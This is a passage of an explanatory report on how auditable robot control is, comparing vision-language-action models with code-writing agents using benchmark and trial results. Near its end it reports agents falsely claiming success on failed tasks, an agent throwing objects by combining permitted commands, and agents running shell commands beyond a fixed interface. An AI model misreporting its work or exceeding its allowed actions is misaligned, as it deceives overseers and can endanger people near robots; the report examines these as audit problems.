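The investigator also needs the weights. Physical Intelligence released π0's weights in February 2025, so outsiders can rerun that model. In October 2026 it opened a test version of a cloud service that runs its latest models for customers' robots. A customer of that service could reproduce an accident only if the company had kept the exact version of the model involved.

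Faults are much harder to locate in a bare VLA than in a program. An investigator can usually find when the movement went wrong, but a VLA outputs no coordinates for the objects it handles. If the gripper closes beside a cup, the network may have got the cup's position wrong, confused the cup with another object or learned a poor grasp, and the commands could be identical in all three cases.

Experiments can narrow the possible explanations for a robot's mistake. Suppose a robot puts a yellow sponge in the bowl instead of the banana. An investigator can edit the sponge out of the recorded image, run the network on both versions with the same starting noise, and compare the commands. A large difference would show that the sponge affected the movement, but not whether the network had mistaken it for a banana or had learned to grasp the nearest object.

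### A minute of movement

Several of the two-armed robots that Black and colleagues used have 14 commanded values, six joints and a gripper for each arm. At 50 Hz, one minute of work produces

14 × 50 × 60 = 42,000 numbers

An eight-hour shift produces about 20 million logged values. Software can scan the log for speed-limit violations, find when a gripper closed, or measure how far two runs differed. It can also reconstruct each gripper's path from the joint angles and the robot's dimensions. Suppose the robot knocks over a glass while clearing a table, and an auditor has only the instruction and the log of commands.

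| Question | Can the auditor answer it? |
|---|---|
| When did the left gripper receive the command to close? | Yes |
| How fast was the arm meant to be moving at that moment? | Yes, from successive joint angles |
| Did the arm follow its commands? | Only with readings from the joint sensors |
| Did the network detect the glass? | No |
| Was the robot trying to pick up the glass or the plate behind it? | No, unless the path makes it obvious |
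| Would the arm have stopped for a person's hand? | No, this needs a new test |

A video would help show what happened, but not which objects the network had detected. The block program's log would have far fewer entries, one per function call, each containing the function's name and usually the object's.

π0 also computes commands that never reach the robot, because each chunk contains 50 and the robot usually executes 25. A recorder that saved the rest would show what the network had planned for the following half second. After a collision, an investigator could see whether the arm had been about to slow down or to continue at the same speed. The unused commands would still give no reason.

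### Data, instructions and trials

Auditors can also examine what went into the model and how it behaves. OpenVLA's developers released its weights, code and robot data, which consists of 970,000 demonstrations from a public collection. An auditor can search the demonstrations for glasses or knives and find out which robots handled them. The OpenVLA paper also reports that the team dropped one dataset for the last third of training because the model kept predicting the movements in it poorly. But OpenVLA is built on Llama 2 and two image encoders, whose developers did not release their training data, so even in this unusually open model, some of the training data can't be checked.

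Commercial developers disclose less. Public datasets made up only 9.1% of π0's training mixture, and Google collected thousands of hours of demonstrations for Gemini Robotics on its own robots. Even full access to the training data would not settle how a model behaves. Black and colleagues say it remains unclear how to predict what data a robot needs for near-perfect performance. A clumsy demonstration in the data is also not evidence of a defect, because Black's team deliberately includes lower-quality ones to teach the model to recover from mistakes, which it does not learn from polished demonstrations alone.

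The instruction is easy to record and read, and it shows what someone asked for, which matters if the request itself was dangerous. Some systems also record smaller steps. In one of Black and colleagues' tests, a person or a second model gave π0 about 30 short instructions, such as which object to pick up next, while it cleared a table. From a log of these instructions, an auditor could see which object the robot was supposed to be handling, but not whether the network had identified it correctly.

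The most direct evidence about a VLA comes from running it. Google tested Gemini Robotics on 85 tasks. Some had conditions similar to those in training, while others changed the background or lighting, reworded the instruction, or moved or replaced the objects. An auditor can test these changes separately in the same way to find out which ones cause failures, without knowing how the network works.

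Success on one task is weak evidence of success on another. In Google's tests of more than 200 tasks, Gemini Robotics 2.5 closed the lid of a black toolbox in 93% of attempts but swept rubbish into a dustpan in only 52%, according to a Chinese news report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). It succeeded 96% of the time on a Mercedes-Benz production line. At that rate, a robot handling one part a minute would still fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift.

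Outsiders often cannot run such tests. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (July 2026) describes the model's inputs and intended use, but only selected testers have access to the model.

The number of trials matters as well. Black and colleagues ran most of their tests ten times per task. Ten successes in ten attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of about 26%. At the same confidence, showing that a robot fails less than once in 100 attempts takes 299 consecutive trials without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 takes about 30,000. These figures apply only to conditions like those in the trials, and a developer who retrains the model has to start the count again.

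## Why did vision-language-action models overtake generated code?

VLAs were harder to audit than generated programs, but they could do physical work that the programs did badly or not at all. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) found that by February 2026 every leading company attempting the hardest household and industrial tasks used a robot model with large-scale pretraining. Many of these models were VLAs, while others started from video prediction, simulation or recordings of physical work. Most of the change happened between 2023 and 2025, before coding agents became good at controlling robots.

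### Skills that are hard to program

A program can use only the information that its functions return. In *Gemini Robotics*, the code-writing model Gemini Robotics-ER had functions for moving the grippers, one that returned each object's centre and size, and another that suggested a position and angle for a grasp. These are enough to put a banana in a bowl. But the centre and size of a crumpled dress don't show which layer is on top, and they change as soon as the robot pulls the cloth. The program can get a suggested grasp for a named part, such as a sleeve, but no function describes how the rest of the dress is lying.

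Contact causes similar trouble. A robot pressing a lid onto a container has to respond to how the lid bends and slips, and none of Google's functions sets or measures force. An engineer could add a function that does, but the program would then need rules for how hard to press, in which direction, and what to do when a corner pops back up.

Gemini Robotics-ER also reacted more slowly than a VLA, because it could respond only between programs. This was fast enough in one of Google's logs, where the gripper closed on a banana, the measured distance between its fingers was zero, and the model treated this as a miss and tried again. But cloth that slips halfway through a pull needs the much quicker corrections that a VLA can make.

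A person who folds clothes well may be unable to write down the rules, but can steer a robot's arms through the task while software records the images and movements. Daniela Rus, director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, has argued that physics equations cannot capture jobs such as folding laundry, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*. Her colleague Russ Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robots began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers had previously programmed by hand. Auditors lose something when recovery is learned, because a hand-written recovery routine is a branch in the code that they can read and test.

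Demonstrations also became cheaper to collect. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, an essay by a roboticist who used to favour planning and modular methods, credits much of this to ALOHA, a low-cost design for steering two robot arms by hand. A mobile ALOHA kit with four arms costs a little over $30,000, about the price of a single research arm a few years earlier. According to the essay, SayCan's skills worked only in certain contexts and did not combine well. Better language models could not fix this, because what was missing was data from robots doing things.

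### What RT-2 and π0 showed

Generated programs had a clear advantage over the end-to-end networks of 2022 because the language model that wrote them had learned about far more objects and ideas than any set of robot demonstrations contained. RT-2 brought much of that knowledge into the network that moved the arm. Brohan and colleagues compared it with RT-1 in unfamiliar conditions on more than 280 tasks, most of which involved picking things up and putting them down. RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, against 32% for RT-1.

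The best version of RT-2 succeeded in 60% of trials on instructions that required knowledge absent from the robot data, such as moving a can to the person with glasses, compared with 17% for RT-1. Arithmetic remained difficult. The same version succeeded only 25% of the time when the robot had to move a banana to the answer to a small sum.

Training on web data accounts for much of this ability. A 5-billion-parameter version of RT-2 with no web training averaged 9% success on the unfamiliar tasks, while one that started from a web-trained model averaged 42%. But RT-2 was poor at folding towels, wiping, using tools and grasping objects by their handles, so in 2023 a VLA still failed at most of the delicate work that programs could not do.

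Five roboticists then left Google to help found Physical Intelligence, which focused on dexterity, Lee writes. Black and colleagues gathered about 10,000 hours of demonstrations for π0, covering 68 tasks on seven robot set-ups. They then trained the model further for particular jobs, using about 5 hours of data for the simplest and 100 hours or more for the most complex.

π0's tasks were much harder than RT-2's. One robot pulled crumpled clothes out of a bin, folded them and stacked them. Another assembled a cardboard box, holding some flaps down while folding others and bracing the box against the table. A third packed six eggs into a carton and closed it. Across ten trials per task, π0 averaged more than half the maximum score on each of seven complex tasks. The scores include partial credit, so an average above half doesn't mean π0 finished most of its attempts. A robot that cleared half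 the objects from a table, for example, would score 0.5 out of 1.

Being a VLA was not enough to achieve this. Black and colleagues also trained OpenVLA on their data, but it did far worse than π0 on simpler tasks such as folding a flat shirt and bagging groceries. They attribute the difference to OpenVLA's lack of action chunks.

Brohan and colleagues tested RT-2 against other neural networks, and Black and colleagues did the same with π0, but neither team compared its model with generated programs. The papers show that VLAs improved quickly on earlier networks, which is weaker evidence that VLAs had overtaken code.

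### Google's comparison of code and demonstrations

*Gemini Robotics*, published in March 2025, comes closer to a direct test because one laboratory tried several methods on the same type of two-armed robot. In the first method, Gemini Robotics-ER wrote code using the functions described above, with no demonstrations of the task. In the second, the same model received ten demonstrations in its prompt, as text that gave the object and gripper positions and described each action. It then wrote a series of gripper positions for the new scene instead of a program. This is called in-context learning because the model learns only from the prompt, and its weights stay the same.

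| Task | Trials per method | Code | Ten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulation** | | | |
| Lift a banana | 50 | 86% | 96% |
| Put a banana in a bowl | 50 | 84% | 96% |
| Put a mug on a plate | 50 | 72% | 74% |
| Put a bowl on a dish rack | 50 | 60% | 36% |
| Pass a banana to the other arm, then put it in a bowl | 50 | 54% | 96% |
| Put three fruits in a bowl | 50 | 16% | 4% |
| Put a toy in a box and close the flaps | 50 | 0% | 54% |
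| Average | | 53% | 65% |
| **Real robot** | | | |
| Pass a banana to the other arm, then put it in a bowl | 10 | 30% | 70% |
| Fold a dress | 9 | 0% | 56% |
| Wipe up a stain with a sponge | 9 | 44% | 67% |
| Average | | 25% | 65% |

In simulation, demonstrations outperformed code overall only because of the banana handover and the toy box, the two tasks whose descriptions call for both arms. On the other five, code averaged 64% and demonstrations 61%. Generated code was therefore no worse at ordinary picking and placing, and it was clearly better on the dish rack.

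The gap was wider on the real robot. Google attributes the lower handover rate there to imperfect calibration and other real-world noise, and says that dress folding failed mainly because the model's grasps were not precise enough. With so few trials, the results for single tasks are uncertain. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time for dress folding, 18% for the handover and 64% for wiping, by Fisher's exact test. Only the dress result is strong evidence alone. Across the three tasks, code succeeded in 7 of 28 trials and demonstrations in 18, a difference that is unlikely to be luck.

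The second method dropped the program, but it also gave the model ten successful examples of the task, which may account for some of the improvement. A code-writing model given the same examples might have closed part of the gap. Another result suggests that the program format was only part of the problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an ordinary model with access to the same functions, succeeded in 27% of the simulated trials when it wrote code. That was about half the rate of Gemini Robotics-ER, which Google had trained to understand space and objects better. Generated code could evidently improve a great deal as the models writing it improved, and it did in 2026.

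The second method was not a VLA either. Google tested its VLA, Gemini Robotics, on a different set of 20 tasks taken from its training data, including folding trousers and wrapping a wire around headphones. It exceeded 80% on half of them, while others, such as inserting a shoelace, remained difficult. The VLA had learned from thousands of hours of demonstrations on this type of robot, while the code-writing model had learned from none. Google's separate 85-task test of the VLA includes versions of the handover and dress tasks, but its results are averaged over groups of tasks. Google's report therefore has no figures that directly compare code with the VLA on the same task.

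Google's best evidence for the VLA is its success on tasks much harder than any Google attempted with code. Versions trained further on 2,000 to 5,000 demonstrations of each task averaged 79% success on six long tasks. In one, the robot folded a sheet of paper into a fox's head, where a small error in any of the four folds could ruin the result. In another, it packed a lunch by sliding bread into a narrow plastic bag, zipping the bag, sealing a container of grapes and closing the lunch bag. This took more than two minutes, and the robot succeeded in all 20 trials. When Google trained the same network on these demonstrations without the earlier general training, it failed at every task.

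Shorter skills needed much less data. With at most 100 demonstrations, which took 15 minutes to an hour in total, the model succeeded more than 70% of the time on seven of eight tasks. An engineer would probably need longer than that to write and debug a reliable routine for putting bread in a bag. This saving in time depends on the thousands of hours of recordings Google had already made, so it mainly benefits laboratories that can afford such recordings or users who build on someone else's model.

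### The 100,000-year data gap

At the largest robotics research conference in May 2025, six roboticists debated whether data would "solve" the field. *Science Robotics* published their arguments that August in *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025). The moderator, Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, gave his own view in an accompanying editorial.

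In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, Goldberg (2025) starts from an estimate by Kevin Black, one of π0's developers, that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of data, and π0's 10,000 hours come to 1.1 years. That dataset had taken just under a year to collect, so collecting as much robot data as these models train on would take about 100,000 years at the same rate.

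Goldberg doubts that other sources can fill the gap soon. Simulation works well for robots that fly or walk, but handling objects depends on friction and tiny deformations that are very hard to model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but researchers cannot yet recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from it.

Goldberg's solution is to combine learned models with conventional engineering, such as motion planning and inverse kinematics, so that robots become reliable enough to sell and can collect data while they work. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, which takes this approach with its package-sorting machines. Over four years, the machines sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data. They still drop a package a few times an hour, and human operators help when they do.

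This approach would preserve some auditability, because engineers can test, repair and replace each module separately. It does less to defend code-as-policy, because the modules Goldberg has in mind are algorithms that engineers write and maintain, and a language model need not write any of them. He also accepts that end-to-end models will eventually outperform conventional engineering, and disagrees with their supporters mostly about when that will happen.

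Three months later, the start-up Generalist declared in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* that data no longer limits robotics. Its model was trained on 270,000 hours, or about 31 years, of people and robots handling objects. The company was adding more than 10,000 hours a week, which is more than Goldberg's largest dataset contained. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 1,700 years, although Generalist says its collection is accelerating.

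A robot may not need nearly that much. Goldberg's comparison treats robot data as if it had to match the web in size, but most VLAs start from a model that has already learned from the web, and RT-2's results show how much that helps. Generalist also found that its model's errors fell predictably as it added data:

error = (*D*c / *D*)^α

*D* is the number of recorded movement sequences in the general training data, and *D*c and α are constants that the company fits to its measurements for each type of work. If α were 0.1, each doubling of the data would cut the error by about 7%. A developer could use such a curve to estimate how much more data a job requires. But the error measures how far the model's predicted movements differ from recorded ones, and a model with a small average error can still make one bad movement and drop a glass. In tests on real robots, more general training did raise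 success rates, to as high as 99% in some cases, but the best results also needed more than 550 hours of task-specific demonstrations.

Not all supporters of scaling expect human demonstrations to be enough. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* predicts that data will solve robotics "eventually", and that robots will have to collect much of it themselves through practice. In the debate, Leslie Kaelbling of MIT objected that data reveals patterns without giving understanding. She wanted robots to keep explicit mathematical models, especially where safety matters: "Without models, we risk systems that work, until they suddenly don't." Tedrake, on the opposing side, said robots would probably need both data and models.

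The scaling argument remains weakest on reliability. Generalist's *GEN-1* describes a successor trained on half a million hours of data, which the company acknowledges does not solve all tasks. The Robot Report notes that robots need success rates above 99% to be useful in some jobs. Rivière and Denain estimate that robots picking items in warehouses already exceed that rate, in stable surroundings that companies can design for the robots. Physical Intelligence's robots averaged about 52% on a set of harder tasks, including unlocking a door with a key. Most of the tasks that robots performed commercially in early 2026 were simple, and purpose-built systems already did them well.

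## Can coding agents now match vision-language-action models?

In Google's 2025 tests, a model that wrote code failed all nine attempts to fold a dress. *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (Jia, Lin et al., 2026) reports that a coding agent with no training for the task folded a towel in all five trials, using two robot arms and taking 51 minutes on average. Systems built on general-purpose models now beat VLAs on some simulated benchmarks, partly because they handle unfamiliar instructions better. But they are still far too slow for tasks where objects keep moving.

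### Removing the ready-made skills

Early code-as-policy systems owed much of their success to the primitives that engineers gave them. To measure how much, Fu and colleagues varied the functions available to the 12 language models they tested, running 100 trials of each task in each setting. In the easiest setting, the models had high-level functions and the simulator's exact object positions. In the hardest, they had only low-level functions, such as the inverse kinematics solver, and no examples of how to use them. Average success fell as the researchers removed this help, and in the hardest setting every model scored below the human-written programs' success rate of 88.5%.

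Feedback recovered much of the loss. Most models did better when they could read their program's printed output and error messages and then write another program. Adding camera images directly made them worse, perhaps because models have rarely trained on code and pictures of physical work together. They did better when a vision-language model described in words what had changed in the scene. The team built an agent, CaP-Agent0, that used these descriptions, a library of nine functions taken from earlier successful programs, and several candidate programs at each turn. With only low-level primitives, it matched or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks. The human programs ran once without revision, so the agent had the advantage of retrying.

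Fu and colleagues also compared CaP-Agent0 with three VLAs on 30 tasks from LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark that alters tasks the VLAs have trained on. When objects swapped positions, π0.5, a 2025 successor to π0, succeeded about 25% of the time and the agent 20%. When the instruction asked for a different object, π0.5 succeeded less than 1% of the time and the agent about 16%. OpenVLA and π0 averaged 0% in both tests.

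The team says the VLAs failed on changed instructions because they were trained on different ones. For example, LIBERO-PRO might replace "put the moka pot on the stove" with "put the frypan on the stove". If every demonstration in that scene moved the moka pot, the network could predict the right movements from the picture alone, so training did little to make it use the words. It will then probably reach for the moka pot whatever the instruction. In a program, the changed word becomes the argument of a function, so the detector searches for a different object, but the agent still failed about five times in six.

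### Stronger models, less help

The models in that study dated from 2025 or earlier. In September 2026, Lyu and colleagues tested newer ones in CodeActionBench and gave them less help, with no depth camera, object detector or suggested grasps. The agents had to pick out points in the camera images themselves, and geometry functions converted those points into positions. Nine combinations of a model and the software that runs it each attempted 25 simulated tasks three times, for a total of 675 attempts.

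OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that month, succeeded in 73.3% of its attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 49.3%, and the weakest combination in 2.7%. Astra was also the fastest, but its median attempt took 477 seconds. In 8 of Astra's 20 failures, the team could not confirm that the robot had reached the right place. In the other 12, the robot got there but did not secure the object, complete the step or keep the result in place.

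Lyu and colleagues did not run a VLA on these tasks, so the 73.3% does not show that Astra would beat one. They also tested only one arrangement of objects per task. The result still shows how quickly code-writing models improved, because Astra had to do much of the perception that earlier systems left to specialised networks.

### An agent that writes code as it works

Jia and colleagues applied this approach to real robots, also in September. Their system, Agent as Policy, uses a general-purpose coding agent, usually OpenAI's Codex running Astra. The agent receives an instruction, sometimes with a picture or video of the desired result, and documentation for a robot interface with seven commands. These include taking pictures, moving the gripper or joints to a target, and opening or closing the gripper.

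The agent requests images, then writes and runs a Python program to locate objects and calculate a target for the gripper, which it sends to the robot. Conventional software plans the joint movements, keeps them within set limits and reports how far the arm ended up from the target. The agent then examines new images and decides whether to continue, revise its code or try something else. It stops when it judges the task complete or gives up, and a person decides whether it succeeded.

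The researchers found ordinary picking and placing too easy to be informative, so they chose harder tasks. They also built a faster version, which submits a short sequence of measurements and movements at once. If a measurement fails or the arm misses its target, the sequence stops and control returns to the agent. The times and model fees below are averages over successful trials.

| Task | Success | Minutes | Cost | Success, faster version | Minutes | Cost |
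|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble four pairs of parts | 8/10 | 37.2 | $16.62 | 5/5 | 7.6 | $3.82 |
| Build a pyramid | 10/10 | 21.6 | $11.69 | 5/5 | 10.0 | $4.19 |
| Build two towers | 10/10 | 20.6 | $9.92 | 5/5 | 6.6 | $2.82 |
| Build a six-block tower | 9/10 | 28.2 | $14.93 | Not tested | | |
| Turn six dice to a given number | 10/10 | 37.9 | $21.07 | 5/5 | 17.1 | $7.52 |
| Throw an object at a target | 9/10 | 11.1 | $8.24 | 4/5 | 3.6 | $1.69 |
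| Fold a towel, one end at a time | 5/5 | 50.8 | $24.14 | Not tested | | |
| Fold a towel, both ends together | 3/5 | 21.4 | $7.46 | Not tested | | |

The agent succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of the eight configurations, partly because it could change its approach. In one assembly run, a tube fell over when the gripper released it. The agent tilted its next grasp by 15 degrees, lowered the tube upright and backed the gripper away to check that it stood. Before inserting a pin, it enlarged part of a camera image to inspect the alignment. The run took 48.6 minutes, with 68% spent on reasoning and 24% on robot movement.

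### Agents against fixed programs

Jia and colleagues also tested two systems in which agents write a program in advance. Both came out in July 2026 and were co-written by Goldberg, who had argued for combining learning with conventional engineering. In GaP (Graph as Policy), several agents connect perception, planning and movement skills into a graph and improve it in simulation. ASPIRE debugs its programs using records of their runs, searches through variations and saves useful skills. Jia's team also let ASPIRE refine its programs on the real robot, then froze them for the final trials. All three systems used Astra.

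| Task | GaP, simulation | GaP, real robot | ASPIRE, simulation | ASPIRE, real robot | Agent as Policy, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs of parts | 8/25 | 0/5 | 25/25 | 2/5 | 5/5 |
| Four pairs of parts | 1/25 | 0/10 | 20/25 | 0/10 | 8/10 |
| Pyramid | 3/25 | 0/10 | 25/25 | 1/10 | 10/10 |

With only five trials each, ASPIRE's deficit on two pairs of parts could be luck, since equally good methods would show a gap that large about 17% of the time. The differences on the other two tasks are far too large to be luck. Jia and colleagues adapted both rival systems to their own robot, and the original developers might have got better results. But Jia's team offers a plausible explanation, which is that a program finished in advance needs a rule for every surprise, whereas an agent can look at what went wrong and write new code.

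A fixed program still has an advantage when it works. ASPIRE's successful runs on two pairs of parts took 2.9 minutes, compared with 9.2 for the agent, and required no further coding by a model. Preparing its pyramid program cost about $78, roughly the price of seven pyramid runs by the original agent. A factory that repeated the job thousands of times would save money with a fixed program if it could be made reliable enough.

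### Control without a program

Astra can also move a robot without writing any code. Williams notes that earlier general-purpose models gave high-level instructions to a robotics model, while Astra can specify exact positions for the gripper. Soon after Astra's release, an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and asked for a painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. The fifth attempt came out well. This direct control resembles a VLA's, but conventional software still calculates the joint angles, and nobody has trained Astra specifically on robot movements.

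*RoboICL* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a single function, which accepts up to 25 steps of movement for two arms. Each step has 14 numbers, which specify the changes in position and rotation for each gripper and how wide to open it. Ordinary code rejects invalid steps and executes the rest. The next request to the model contains the new images and a record of what the robot did. The prompt can also include a recorded demonstration in the same format, for in-context learning.

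Liu and colleagues tested this system on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark for robots with two arms. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) explains that RoboDojo has 42 tasks in five categories: generalisation, memory, long tasks, precision and open-ended instructions. Each entry receives a success rate and a score out of 100 that gives credit for partial progress. According to *HexaShell* (2026), RoboDojo averages both measures within each category and then across the five categories.

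Astra's scores were uneven in its official test, which gave it no demonstrations. It scored 34 on open-ended instructions, compared with 9 for the best of four trained robot models that Liu's team compared. On precision tasks it scored 13, while the best of those models scored 38. RoboICL raised Astra's precision score to 39 with one demonstration in the prompt for most tasks. It scored 78 on putting a coin through a slot, where no robot model scored above 19, and averaged 51 over 30 tasks, against 34 for the best robot model.

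RoboICL's average omits the 12 generalisation tasks and is often based on fewer trials than the official scores. Small samples can mislead. RoboICL scored 100 at building a tower when tested on five arrangements of the blocks, but 81 when tested on fifty. On a real arm, its average score across three tasks rose from 14 with no demonstrations to 79 with three, over five trials per task. With a larger towel, the towel-folding score dropped from 100 to 40, apparently because the model followed the demonstrated movements too closely.

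### Where the RoboDojo ranking stands

Astra's lead on RoboDojo lasted less than a month. By 30 September, a system from the company Simate was first, according to Gasgoo's *GenRobot Helps Simate Top the RoboDojo Embodied Intelligence Evaluation Leaderboard* (2026). In October, 高 (2026) reported in *星动纪元VPP2获RoboDojo榜首* that VPP2, a world-action model, had taken the lead. Agents had overtaken it by November, when the agent system Auriga had the highest average, according to *Auriga Technical Report* (2026).

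| RoboDojo entry | What controls the robot | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, original entry | A general-purpose model, directly | 22.5% |
| VPP2 | A world-action model | 32.3% |
| PyRUA-Lean | An agent using tools or code | 50.4% |
| GO-3 Nano Preview | An agent and a world-action model | 56.4% |
| Auriga | An agent using Astra | 57.7% |

Auriga and the original entry use the same model, so the difference between 22.5% and 57.7% comes entirely from the software around it. Other teams got different results with Astra. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, reached 26.9% by giving it demonstrations. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports 15.6% with a simple set-up, compared with 6.9% for a version of π0.5 that the team trained on RoboDojo. It also reports 81.9% when Astra could study demonstrations and take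 up to ten times the normal number of steps, though the average attempt then lasted more than three hours.

Success also varies widely between tasks, which the ranking doesn't show. *ReWeave* (2026) describes another agent, which succeeded 58.3% of the time in its developers' own RoboDojo tests. It stacked bowls in nine of ten trials but failed every trial at folding clothes, hanging mugs and sweeping blocks. Developers originally turned to VLAs for jobs like folding.

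### Will general-purpose models replace specialised ones?

Researchers disagree about whether models like Astra will make specialised robot models unnecessary. Williams quotes Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, who thinks it "totally possible" for one large model to handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, objects that Astra is too slow, reacts poorly to sudden changes and is too large to run on board a robot. Robots would probably still need a smaller model to use when their internet connection fails.

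Recent progress favours Zhang's view. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (23 November 2026) ranks general-purpose models first and second in its index of robot-control systems, ahead of every dedicated robot model. On the five benchmarks Playground has followed longest, the share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% between August and November. If that pace continues, Playground expects the best system to complete 90% of the hardest tasks on a prominent benchmark for real robots within a year, taking minutes over each task and costing roughly $12 a time. This forecast projects a year ahead from only three months of progress.

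Model size may be the easier of Shen's objections to answer. Jia and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter open model on 5,658 successful simulated runs by Astra. On one simulated benchmark, this raised the model's success rate from 0.8% to 57.5%, compared with 70.6% for Astra. Another open model, running on the team's own hardware, packed four objects into a box in all five real-world trials, as Astra did. But it took an average of 582 seconds, while Astra took 413, so a model run locally is not necessarily faster.

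Speed is a bigger obstacle than the benchmark rankings show, because simulators usually pause while the model computes. In *ReWeave*'s bowl-stacking trials, the robot moved for about 24 seconds, but the average trial lasted 26 minutes, including the simulator's own computing time. The agent made about 43 decisions, or one every 37 seconds. π0 computes a new chunk of movement every half second, so the agent would have to be roughly 70 times faster to respond as often.

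*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* also reports trials on eight real robot set-ups, where Astra received written guidance but no demonstrations. Astra succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts at picking up and placing rigid objects, but in none of 11 at inserting a plug. It was also slow, and real robots cannot pause the world while the model thinks. On a humanoid, Astra spent about 90% of each run thinking, and a single attempt to pick up and drop an object took over an hour. Zhou and colleagues measured 40% success overall in their own real-robot tests without demonstrations, and Astra failed some tasks every time.

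For now, general-purpose models are a realistic alternative to VLAs for tasks where the objects stay still and speed isn't important, such as assembling a few parts in a laboratory. VLAs remain better suited to handling cloth that slips or working around people who walk past. Shorter thinking times would widen the range of tasks that general-purpose models can do, as Jia and colleagues' faster version already has.

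### The five checks on a coding agent

Coding agents bring back code, but only some of its auditability. A fixed program is the whole policy, whereas a coding agent's policy also includes the model that processes the images and determines which program to write next.

| Check | What returns with the code | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the policy before it runs | Each short program, once the agent has written it | The rule for choosing the next program |
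| Testing it by machine against rules | Tests of a single program | Proofs about the whole task |
| Bounding what it can do | Limits on each command | A ban on behaviour that allowed commands can combine to produce |
| Reproducing a run | The robot's commands | The model's decisions |
| Locating a fault | Errors in calculation and movement | The reason for a wrong judgement |

Suppose a coding agent receives the earlier instruction to put up to three blocks that are left of the bowl into the bowl. After looking at a picture, it might write this program to pick up the first block:

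```python
1  x, y, z = point_at_pixel(412, 233)
2  move_gripper(x, y, z + 0.10)
3  move_gripper(x, y, z + 0.01)
4  close_gripper()
5  take_picture("wrist")
```

A reader can see that the gripper will move to 10 centimetres above a point, descend and close. But line 1 doesn't show that the point is on a block or that the block is left of the bowl, and the limit of three is missing too. In the fixed program, line 8 contained both the position rule and the limit. Here the model applied them when it chose pixel (412, 233), and it has to apply them again for every later block. A reviewer has no program to read before the task starts.

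A person could approve each program as the agent writes it. At 30 seconds each, reviewing 43 decisions like those in the bowl-stacking trials would add about 21 minutes to a 26-minute run. The programs can also be hard to judge. In one of Jia and colleagues' runs, the agent fitted a flat surface to depth measurements of a pin it was holding, estimated where the tip was and calculated a corrected gripper position. An engineer could check that geometry in 30 seconds only if they already knew the program's purpose.

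Direct control gives an auditor even less to read. Liu and colleagues describe RoboICL as auditable because it has one function and ordinary code validates every command. An operator can log each request, the numbers the model returns and its short note about what it intends. But the numbers come straight from the network, as in a VLA.

Automated tools can run each short program in simulation before it reaches the robot, or reject it if any target lies below the table. A rule that spans several programs, such as moving at most three blocks, needs separate software that keeps count throughout the task. Yang and colleagues' model checker could examine every path through a finished program, but a coding agent writes its later programs during the task. Testing the agent as a whole therefore requires trials, as with a VLA. Showing with 95% confidence that four-pair assembly fails less than 1%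 of the time would take 299 consecutive successes, or about 185 hours and nearly $5,000 in model fees at the averages above. The faster version would need about 38 hours and $1,100.

An interface can set firm limits on each command, which is an improvement on a VLA that has no such layer. Zhou and colleagues allow at most 20 centimetres of movement and a quarter turn per command, but they warn that these checks do not guarantee a collision-free path. Leaving out a dangerous function is much less effective than it was with high-level primitives. Jia and colleagues' interface has seven commands, none of them for throwing, yet the agent threw objects at a target by swinging the arm and opening the gripper mid-swing.

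A coding agent may also have full access to an ordinary computer. Liang and colleagues' 2022 system rejected any program that contained an import statement, whereas Jia's agent can use any available Python library and run shell commands. Anthropic found that, on a good run, a general-purpose model could write and download its own tools to walk a four-legged robot slowly through a maze. Unless the operator restricts the computer, a reviewer cannot list in advance all the functions the agent might call. Limits that the agent sets for itself are not dependable either. In one real-robot trial with Astra, a robot hand's finger joints stalled under load, and the only protection was a temperature threshold that the model had chosen. The hand reached 62°C before the threshold interrupted the attempt.

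An investigator can reproduce a run's commands from the logs, as with a fixed program, but reproducing the agent's decisions is harder. In CodeActionBench, Astra solved 22 of the 25 tasks at least once but failed 11 of its 66 attempts at those tasks, even though each task's objects started in the same places every time.

The return of code helps most with finding faults. In the run with the pin, the log contains the position the program calculated, a movement request with almost the same numbers, and a report that the arm missed its target. An investigator can therefore tell a bad estimate from a bad movement, which is rarely possible with a VLA alone. Lyu and colleagues used similar records to classify all but six of 491 failed attempts by the stage where they went wrong, but they also had the simulator's record of where each object was, which isn't available for a real kitchen.

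Errors of judgement remain hard to explain. In a RoboDojo task, Astra concluded that a mug was hanging from a peg because the handle and the peg overlapped in the camera image, and the mug ended up on the table. The log would show this conclusion, but no faulty line of code caused it. An auditor cannot rely on the agent's own report instead. In CodeActionBench, Astra wrongly reported success in 3 of its 20 failures, and Claude Opus 5, running on the benchmark's own software, did so in 13 of 38. The fixed block program also reported attempts as successes, but someone reading its code could find that mistake before the robot moved.

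### Freezing the code after practice

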